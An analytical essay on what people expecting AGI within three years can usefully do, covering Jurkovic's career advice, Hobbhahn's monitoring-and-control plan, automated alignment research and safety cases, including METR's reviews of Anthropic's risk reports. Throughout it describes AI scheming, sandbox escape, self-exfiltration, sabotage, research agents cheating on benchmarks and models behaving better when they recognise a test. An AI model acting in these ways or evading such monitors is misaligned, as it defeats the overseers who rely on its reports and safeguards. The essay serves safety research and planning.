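# Robustly good actions for people who expect AGI within three years

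## The question and the list it began with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some forecasters, researchers and company employees expect it within about three years. People who share that expectation have to decide what to do with the time, knowing that they may be wrong about the date, how hard such a system is to make safe, and who will be in charge when it arrives. The question is which actions are worth taking even if they are wrong about these things.

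In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI arrives. People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, which leaves out how widely the probability is spread. Suppose two people both give a median of the end of 2029. One puts 10 per cent on AGI by the end of 2027 and 10 per cent on a date after 2035, while the other puts 30 per cent on each. The second person has far more reason to prepare both for AGI next year and for a long wait. "Short timelines" here means a median about three years away or less.

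The date also depends on which event a forecaster has in mind, so two forecasters who seem to be years apart may be dating different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks several milestones, including the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists other events that people date, including the moment when AI takes over AI research and the "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

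Frontier companies, often called labs, train the most capable AI models; they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their more capable successors, so that each round of progress could speed up the next and leave people less time to check it. People disagree about how close this is. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated in late 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). It also estimated that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Mowshowitz reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement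 less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

### The post of December 2024

Nikola Jurkovic published an early list of answers in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024). He drew on several small workshops he had run on the subject, with about 50 participants, though he describes the result as mostly his own thinking. He assumed a median arrival date of 2027 for AGI without arguing for it.

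Jurkovic defines AGI as a system that can do 95 per cent of the remote labour that existed in 2022. He doubts that the choice of definition matters much, because once AI automates AI research, it should soon meet every other definition, unless a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe intervenes. One commenter disagreed, arguing that AI might take over most remote jobs without automating research, because a lot of research depends on complex low-level code, which language models still struggled with. The disagreement matters because one of Jurkovic's recommendations assumes that AGI will finish whatever people leave undone.

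The post's scenario has two parts. In 2025 and 2026, people still do most of the work at frontier companies. AI assistants manage most two-hour programming tasks by the end of 2025 and multi-day ones by the end of 2026. At that point the US government places the companies under oversight close to nationalisation. From 2027, AI agents make up most of the leading company's workforce, and AGI follows by the end of that year. By the end of 2028, people can no longer contribute to the technical side of the research.

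For the period before automation, Jurkovic's main priority was to find, very quickly, safe ways of delegating research to AI agents. Another was to learn how to tell whether existing safety measures would stop large numbers of agents from scheming, or secretly working against the people who run them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A pause is a halt to training or using more capable models, by one company or by many. Jurkovic wanted people to set up systems for pausing, and to persuade others to pause, in case nobody could make an adequate safety case. He expected this to get harder as the race intensified. These preparations amount to a pause option, meaning the technical, legal and political means to order a pause and check that it holds.

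After automation, the decisions left to people are what instructions and resources to give the agents. If the person who first scopes the research is deeply confused about AI safety, even a well-meaning population of agents may fail to align the next models. It could also matter a great deal whether a company gives safety 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent of its computing power.

Jurkovic then names four prerequisites for human survival that he thought unmet:

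- **A sensible plan for handing research to AI agents.** Companies had no public account of which safety problems the agents would work on, no commitments of computing power to that work, and an underdeveloped science of telling when a handover is safe.
- **Security good enough to keep states from stealing model weights**, the files that contain a trained model.
- **A way through the international tension** that AGI would cause. He put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15 per cent, mostly for this reason.
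- **Nationalisation done well, if it comes**: early enough, from a plan that already exists, and without driving out the people who understand safety.

Safety cases and preparations for a pause are tasks for companies and governments. The list headed "Robustly good actions" is for individuals, which may be why it includes neither.

The list has seven items. Jurkovic began with joining one of the few places that would have real influence over events, and told readers to work out who they wanted to hire them and what they still lacked. He advised researchers elsewhere to multiply the importance of their research by the probability that someone inside a company would use it, with a rough test being whether employees would share it on the company's Slack. Because he expected security clearances, he also advised avoiding drugs, debt and shady acquaintances, and limiting unnecessary foreign contacts.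 The next item was helping to inform important players, which meant being the person they would think to call. He left "the AI safety community" off his list of those players because he thought outsiders without much money, standing or intellectual capital would have little say.

He also advised making a year-by-year plan and said that only the things that must happen before AGI matter, because AGI can do the rest. By "speedrun everything" he meant that someone who plans to do X in order to do Y later should consider trying Y now, for instance by applying directly to a frontier company instead of first spending a year at an irrelevant one to earn credentials. He suggested investing with short timelines in mind, since some assets depend on an early AGI far more than others and money may help with sudden opportunities, though he was unsure what use it would have after superintelligence. The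 last item is adaptability and resilience. It includes thinking through possible futures in advance, so that events come as less of a shock, and not wrecking one's health, because a three-year effort calls for much the same habits as a ten-year one.

Some of this advice has almost no downside under any forecast. A yearly plan and decent sleep are just as useful to someone who expects AGI in 2045. But skipping credentials and dropping every project whose benefits would come after AGI are good advice only if the date is right, and can do significant harm if it is wrong. Jurkovic acknowledges that bets on long timelines exist and says to discount them. His "robustly" therefore seems to cover the various ways events could go if AGI arrives within three years, much more than the possibility that it takes longer.

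### What "robust" can mean

He never defines the word, and it can mean any of three quite different requirements for an action. Here, a "case" is one full set of assumptions about the future, and V(a, s) is the value of action a in case s, compared with doing nothing.

- *Best in every case*: no alternative has a higher V in any case.
- *Good in every case*: V(a, s) is above zero throughout.
- *Never far behind the best*: the gap between V(a, s) and the best available value in that case, which decision theorists call regret, stays small throughout.

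The table compares four options, two of them simplified from examples in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. Investing in today's front-runner AI companies is most valuable if AGI comes soon, since over a longer period their valuations may crash or rivals may overtake them. Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AGI comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

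| Action | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in today's leading AI companies, to fund safety work later | Large gain (10) | Moderate loss (−4) |
| Reach out to high-school students | Nothing (0) | Large gain (10) |
| Look after one's health and keep a yearly plan | Small gain (1) | Small gain (1) |
| Train graduates who can start safety research within months | Solid gain (7) | Solid gain (7) |

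No option here is best in every case. This is usually so, which makes it of little practical use to require an option that is. Healthy habits and training are both good in every case, but habits alone fall 9 points short of the best option in either column, while training never falls more than 3 short. So "good in every case" is a low standard that harmless but nearly irrelevant actions can meet.

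Requiring an action to do good in every case can also be too strict in one respect. If we add a case in which alignment turns out to be easy and extra effort makes no difference, the best value is 0, and training, which costs money, scores perhaps −1. Training no longer does good in every case, but it is still never far behind the best action. The same is true of fire insurance. For AGI, it is usually more useful to call an action robust if it does well, or at least loses little, under each set of assumptions one takes seriously.

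That is close to how planners use the term outside AI. From the early 1990s, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, analysts at the research institute RAND, developed a method called robust decision making. They describe its aim as finding near-term actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes to pass. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts run their models hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan performs across many plausible futures, instead of modelling one best-estimate future. Nobody has a model of AGI politics good enough to justify thousands of runs, so people in this field rely on a handful of cases and a good deal of judgement.

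In writing on AI risk, the idea goes back at least to the last chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 29*, the final instalment of an online reading group's summary of the book, Bostrom recommends projects of "robustly positive value", meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views. This standard is looser than "good in every case", and it also allows for being wrong about ethics. He also wants projects that respond well to extra effort, which helps to exclude those that are harmless but ineffectual. He picks out two aims on these grounds. One is strategic analysis, above all the search for considerations that could turn a seemingly good action into a bad one. The other is building capacity, such as a discerning network of donors. The same chapter contains an earlier version of Jurkovic's advice to attend to what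 must happen before AGI, as Bostrom favours problems whose answers are needed early over timeless ones that better-equipped successors could solve.

Commenters in the reading group raised an objection that applies to every version. If people can put probabilities on the cases, they argued, they should choose the action with the highest expected value, and preferring robustness looks like mere dislike of unknown odds. In the table, someone who gives probability p to the 2028 column should value the investment at 14p − 4 and outreach at 10 − 10p, against a steady 7 for training. The investment wins only if p is above about 79 per cent, and outreach only if p is below 30 per cent. Between those figures, expected value alone favours training. Someone who trusts their own estimate of 85 per cent should choose the investment. Robustness is useful to people who cannot trust their probabilities that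 far, or who, as one commenter suggested, tend to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms.

### Four things to be wrong about

Which cases deserve a column? Four uncertainties account for most of the disagreement about what to do.

The **date** of AGI's arrival determines leverage, meaning how much one unit of finished work changes the outcome. Mowshowitz rejects plans that assume more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that assume the crucial events will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. The case for a later date is serious. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google fall well short of the influential forecasts. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a possible shortage of computing power around 2028 and the chance that AI systems lack a workable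 form of continuous learning.

If alignment is fairly easy, the main dangers are theft, misuse and carelessness, and AI agents can probably do most of the remaining safety research. If it is hard, those agents may produce work that looks sound but isn't, and extra time becomes much more valuable.

By early December 2026, AI companies had shown some signs of cooperating. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. It also reports that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with almost as much access as an employee. Jurkovic nonetheless thought it more likely than not that the companies would race ahead and start recursive self-improvement within three years. Work that depends on the companies'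 goodwill needs to have some value even if he is right.

**Whether governments act.** In the 2024 story, the US government locks down the companies in late 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that senators were still calling for action in the last week of November. Jurkovic puts the chance of a sane global agreement above 20 per cent, so a plan should allow for an agreement without relying on one.

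Even if each of the four questions has only two possible answers, there are sixteen combinations, and the answers affect one another. If a government orders a pause, AGI arrives later. If alignment failures cause visible damage, governments are more likely to act. The most uncomfortable combination is an early date, hard alignment, companies that race and governments that don't intervene. In that case, perhaps nothing an individual can do will turn out well, and one can only ask that an action be little worse than the alternatives.

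### The author's review

In a note added to his post on 12 February 2026, Jurkovic moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. He wrote that his numerical predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and that the progress they described had sped up AI development and adoption less than he expected. But in a separate review he thought the forecasts had held up pretty well, though he had overestimated public attention and scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and slightly overestimated scores on two other benchmarks, one for programming and one for computer use.

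He still endorsed the actions and believed the post had helped people think about their careers. This is only a mild test of robustness, because his median forecast for AGI was three years away when he wrote the list and a little under four years away when he reviewed it (by the end of 2026 he had published a sequel, "Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines"). Advice to hurry still makes sense if AGI is a year further away. The items that depend on the date, such as skipping credentials and dropping long projects, would be seriously tested only if AGI took decades.

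## The view that AI will do most of the safety research, so it must be prepared now

Jurkovic's advice to focus only on what must happen before AGI is part of a wider view that AI systems will soon do most safety research and people should spend the remaining time preparing for that. The argument is that an AI that can do a top researcher's job can run as thousands of copies, and if a fair share of them work on alignment, they could soon produce more than the whole field has so far. One more human paper would then matter little. But the copies cannot supply what has to exist before they start, such as a way to tell whether they are trustworthy, protection against theft, and a sensible list of things for them to work on. This approach also depends little on goodwill, since companies will build AI researchers anyway to improve their products.

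The amount of research this would yield is very uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn (January 2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagines an AI that compresses 100 years of human safety research into less than one. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a much lower estimate by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On assumptions he calls quite optimistic, a year with AI that speeds up work threefold and another with AI that speeds it up tenfold would add about six years of progress, after delays and other frictions halved the benefit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a general reason for caution. When two teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing, so doubling the number of researchers may not double progress. Six extra years of progress would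 still matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI in three years, but they wouldn't make today's human research negligible, as a hundred might.

### Hobbhahn's plan

Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wrote his post partly to prompt others to come up with better plans than his own. He imagines a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and offers to carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays the company by no more than three months. His median forecast was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought that people with later median forecasts should still give this timeline more than a 10 per cent chance, and that there should therefore be a plan for it.

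His assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. He assumes that nobody stops racing, that there is no major new treaty or law, and that research into understanding or supervising advanced AI produces no breakthrough. He also assumes that companies have only improved versions of the tools they had in early 2025.

At least two things must then go right. First, by the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company must protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets to at least level four on RAND's five-level security scale. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself out, nobody can guarantee that whoever runs it will use any of the alignment work. Second, the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must either not be scheming or be scheming in a way that people can detect or stop from succeeding.

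The plan has two layers, the first of which contains the measures Hobbhahn thinks any plan needs. Models of the time wrote out much of their reasoning in plain language. He wants companies to keep it that way, even if this makes models twice as expensive in ordinary use and up to five times as expensive where the stakes are high. While the reasoning is readable and honest, the main defence is to monitor both it and the model's actions closely. If the reasoning stops being readable, the main defence is control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is acting against the people who run it. In either case, the other method serves as a backup. The first layer also includes security, a much better understanding of when and why models scheme, and evaluations that test whether the defences work.

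His second layer contains better alignment training, basic research into how models work and how to supervise them, openness about safety plans, and a company culture that puts safety first. The deadline explains most of this ranking. Monitoring, control and security need no scientific breakthrough, and they offer some protection even if alignment training has failed. Basic research might offer much more, but Hobbhahn thinks it is too risky to depend on with two or three years left. He also doubts that companies could build a strict enough safety culture in that time.

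He acknowledges that a company that won't accept more than three months' delay may not pay extra for readable reasoning either. One commenter thought the first layer was overstated, arguing that if leaving out a backup would very probably lead to catastrophe, the full plan can't be very safe either.

Another commenter objected that the plan assumes governments will not react in time, and so omits work that could make them more likely to act, or to act well. The commenter proposed demonstrating dangerous capabilities, training people to explain misalignment to senior officials, developing methods for verifying that companies obey new rules, and planning what the trailing companies should do if one pulls far ahead. The commenter granted that the US government might well stay out, but said that few had foreseen how much ChatGPT would draw it in. This criticism is fair. A plan that works if governments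 do nothing is prudent, but one that only a company can carry out gives most people little to do. However, good security and reliable tests for scheming would be just as useful to a government that did step in.

### What to do now and what to postpone

Suppose a tool that speeds up research becomes available at time *t*, a project takes a period *d* with that tool, and nobody will use the result before time *u*. If *t* + *d* is no later than *u*, the project can wait, because starting now gains nothing. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* illustrates this with a study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. The study would take five years today, but nobody can use the result until people can get there.

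Suppose AI systems that can do safety research arrive in two years and can finish a given project in a month. If nobody needs the project for three years, it can wait. A test of whether those systems are scheming can't wait, however fast they work, because people will need it on the day the systems arrive. Security work can't wait either, because some of the measures a company will need at that point take years to develop. Research plans also have to be ready before the systems arrive. Hobbhahn suggests that people might do better to write 100 project proposals for AI to execute than to run many experiments themselves, though he says he hasn't thought this through. In an April 2025 follow-up, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he adds that AI can already run many processes that people have designed, and that researchers should prepare now for systems that can come up with the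 research themselves.

Computing power for safety work should also be secured in advance. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that nobody should count on spare computing power being available. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a set of training workloads, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

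Much else can wait. In *You should delay engineering-heavy research* (January 2025), Daniel Paleka compares such projects to a space probe launched in 2025 that a faster one, launched in 2040, overtakes on the way. He went through the papers he had worked on in 2024 and judged that half were mistimed. One tested attacks on models that were soon out of date. Another ran to 56 pages where a quick 15 might have done. He would still do some kinds of work at once:

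- finding security flaws before anyone exploits them;
- research that other people are waiting for;
- projects that build lasting skills;
- results about current systems that could influence policy or open a new line of research, if the author has enough standing for them to spread in time.

For everything else, he suggests assuming that coding time halves every year and asking why the project has to happen now instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

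In this example with invented numbers, a project needs 800 hours of coding and 200 hours of thinking and writing. Finishing it now would save other researchers 200 hours a year, so a two-year wait would lose them 400 hours. The first row uses Paleka's assumption. In the second, automation comes late and coding time falls by only 10 per cent a year.

| Pace of automation | Hours needed in two years | Own hours saved by waiting | Others' hours lost | Net |
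|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time halves yearly | 400 | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| Coding time falls 10% yearly | 848 | 152 | 400 | −248 |

Waiting is better only if the fast case is more than about 55 per cent likely. If nobody would use the result within two years, there is no 400-hour loss, and waiting is better in both rows. Waiting is riskier when the deadline is fixed. A team that sets aside 400 hours just before AGI but needs 848 will be 448 hours short, with no time to make them up. One commenter on Paleka's post had a similar fear that people who save their effort for a final sprint will miss the right moment without noticing.

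In *Will we get automated alignment research*, Hobbhahn expects evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to be among the easier safety work to automate. He still puts evaluations in his first layer, because people need them before they can trust the automation. He expects threat modelling (working out how things could go wrong) and research into models' internals that depends on insight to be harder to automate.

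### What AI researchers managed in 2026

The most encouraging result came from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

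On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so they can be useful without being better than people.

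Chen and colleagues also tried using one model to align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what the plan requires. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought an early version of Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

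Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors graded the results on a six-point scale and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

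The agents did the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' hypotheses, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers correctly identified many of the faults, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

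Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Newer models may do better. Still, these agents failed at judging when evidence is good enough and when to start again, which is a large part of alignment research.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. These are the company's own measurements,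 and they cover research in general, so they don't measure how much safety work the agents do. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, but it also said that it could not assume safety would keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the same few days OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

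### Whether anyone can trust the results

Handing alignment research to AI looks circular to many people. If the first AI researcher is misaligned, it may sabotage the work or pass its faults to its successor, and fewer people check the work with each new generation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this danger and cites a case in which automated checks failed. Anthropic's alignment evaluations detected no severe misalignment in a version of a model that proved very willing to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

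The usual reply is that people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can test. He argues that AI could do a huge amount of this research first, and that the results could help people automate the rest safely. The Anthropic study used checks of this kind. Monitors read the agents' code before it ran, the system kept the agents from accessing the final benchmark, and a later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had simply resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score, and none became a reported method. But Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

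*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer to this reply, because its argument holds even if no AI is scheming. It concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is inferring from a test result how a model would behave in situations where mistakes would be catastrophic, since nobody can safely test it in those situations. Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous system before that happens.

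Another of these tasks is adding up the evidence. Suppose ten tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if the tests are independent, but still 20 per cent if they all share the same blind spot. Copies of a single AI researcher, with the same weights and training, are quite likely to share blind spots, so more of their work could make people more confident without making anyone safer.

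What to prepare therefore depends largely on how closely the alignment of very capable systems resembles the ten failures in the Anthropic study. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. If most of the problem is measurable, preparing benchmarks, security and computing power may be nearly enough. If a large part is not, the most urgent preparation is learning how to train and supervise AI on work that people judge badly. Hobbhahn put that research in his second layer because he doubted that it would produce useful results in time. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is a good reason to give it higher priority, since without that research nobody could tell whether AIs' later work on the same problem was right.

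## The view that no company should proceed without a safety case

AI companies have to decide whether each model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. They usually go ahead unless someone can point to a danger. Supporters of safety cases want to reverse this burden of proof, so that a company takes its next step only if it can give a good argument that the step is safe. The demand looks robust because it doesn't depend on a particular date for AGI or theory of how hard alignment is. Companies should be able to make the argument with little effort if alignment is easy, and their failure to make it is a warning if alignment is hard. People dispute whether anyone could make such an argument for a very capable system within a few years.

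### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a specific decision, such as whether to train a model for two more weeks on a particular cluster without internet access, because "Is this model safe?" is too vague to answer. The top claim states what has to be true for the decision to be yes. The case divides this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each one with evidence, such as test results, inspections or operating records. The step from evidence to sub-claim always relies on assumptions, for instance that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. A good case also lists the findings that would defeat each sub-claim, ideally written down before the tests, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

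*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use into four types. In an argument from inability, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In an argument from control, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitors or a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) would stop it. In an argument from trustworthiness, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't. Fourth, for much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that had earned credibility.

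The inability argument is the easiest of these to test, but it weakens as models become more capable. The control argument should hold for longer, until a model can get around its safeguards. The trustworthiness and deference arguments could in principle hold indefinitely, but they rely on the kind of judgement that, according to Bowkis and colleagues, people tend to get wrong.

Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues discussed practical questions in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, including how to produce a case, how companies and regulators could use it, and what was still missing. The nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries already relied on safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues found little clarity about what one for frontier AI would look like. Two years later, companies are writing documents of this kind, but specialists are not satisfied with the method. In *Clear, Compelling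 Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched for departing from established methods of safety assurance. Borrowing those methods also has limits, because a scheming model or a thief might look for gaps in the engineers' reasoning, which a reactor doesn't do. Methods for arguing safety against an adversary are still quite experimental.

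### A small example

In this invented example, a company is halfway through training a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward, and must decide whether to continue for two more weeks. The top claim of its safety case is that continuing under the present safeguards will not lead to serious harm. The company has identified three ways that harm could happen, and each sub-claim rules one out.

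| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot attack systems outside the company | Other strong models spent a week trying to escape the sandbox and failed | This model is no better at escaping | An escape, or news of a flaw in the sandbox software |
| The model cannot secretly corrupt the company's own code | Monitors caught all 60 attempts that testers planted | Real attempts would resemble the planted ones | Tampering that the monitors missed |
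| Outsiders cannot steal the new weights | Hired hackers failed to reach them | Nobody with access helps a thief | An unexplained copy or login |

The argument needs all three. If reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each, and the three are independent, their confidence in the whole is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident in the whole, they need to be about 99.7 per cent confident in each.

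Those last few percentage points take much more testing. If the monitors catch 59 attempts in a row, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the monitors catch at least 95 per cent of such attempts. For the same confidence that they catch at least 99.7 per cent, testers need about 1,000 catches in a row. A catch rate differs from confidence in a sub-claim, but the amount of testing needed rises in much the same way.

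The remaining 14 per cent is the chance that the argument has a flaw, not the chance of a catastrophe, because many flaws would cause no harm.

Assuming independence makes little difference when sub-claims must all be true. Three sub-claims that are each 95 per cent likely have between an 85 and 95 per cent chance of all being true, however they are linked. The assumption matters much more when safeguards back each other up, as it did for the ten tests that might share a blind spot. If the sandbox and a monitor each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent when the failures are independent, but could be as high as 5 per cent if the model can disable both by taking over one machine.

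Evidence can be linked in the same way. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. If people couldn't detect the reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence.

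The arithmetic also leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. If the company had overlooked a fourth sub-claim that deserved only 90 per cent confidence, the correct overall figure would be 77 per cent, not 86.

### What METR found in two real documents

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to published safety cases. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR 2025). It reviewed two more documents in 2026, and both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it found one argument weak in places and the other inadequate.

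The earlier of the two concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered eight routes by which the model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code, copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions inside governments. It also made four general claims:

- its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own;
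- its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals;
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment;
- the model was too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the existing security and monitoring.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the first three support trustworthiness, and the last combines inability with control.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible. METR read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR agreed or mostly agreed with every general claim except the one about hiding, which it was uncertain about.

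METR's first major objection was that the alignment assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. The second was that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not tested the two models in identical ways. Both findings make a clean assessment less reassuring, though neither shows that the model had dangerous goals.

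The other objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether improved tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, so the final count was zero. METR could not tell how much pressure the follow-up had put on them.

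METR agreed with the conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in use. But a company can't have this evidence when it is deciding whether to continue training a model or release it, and those decisions most need a safety case.

The review improved the report. After Anthropic revised it, METR dropped two of its significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR still wanted Anthropic to state one further assumption, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. Without that assumption, the argument against sabotage risk at other companies would be much weaker. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, an obvious weakness that METR disclosed, but METR only rephrased one minor point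 to protect confidential information. METR hopes to limit Anthropic's power to redactions in future.

In May 2026, METR published a harsher review of another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The report relied on an internal survey with a small sample, coarse questions and unhelpful framing, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The most serious gap was in the reasoning, because AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, long before it fully automated the work.

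METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted it because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. But METR notes in its updated review that the conclusion does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Companies that release models every few months need to make these arguments just as often, and to notice when an old argument does not apply to a new model.

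### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Anthropic's documents were about models already in use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a "north star" but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

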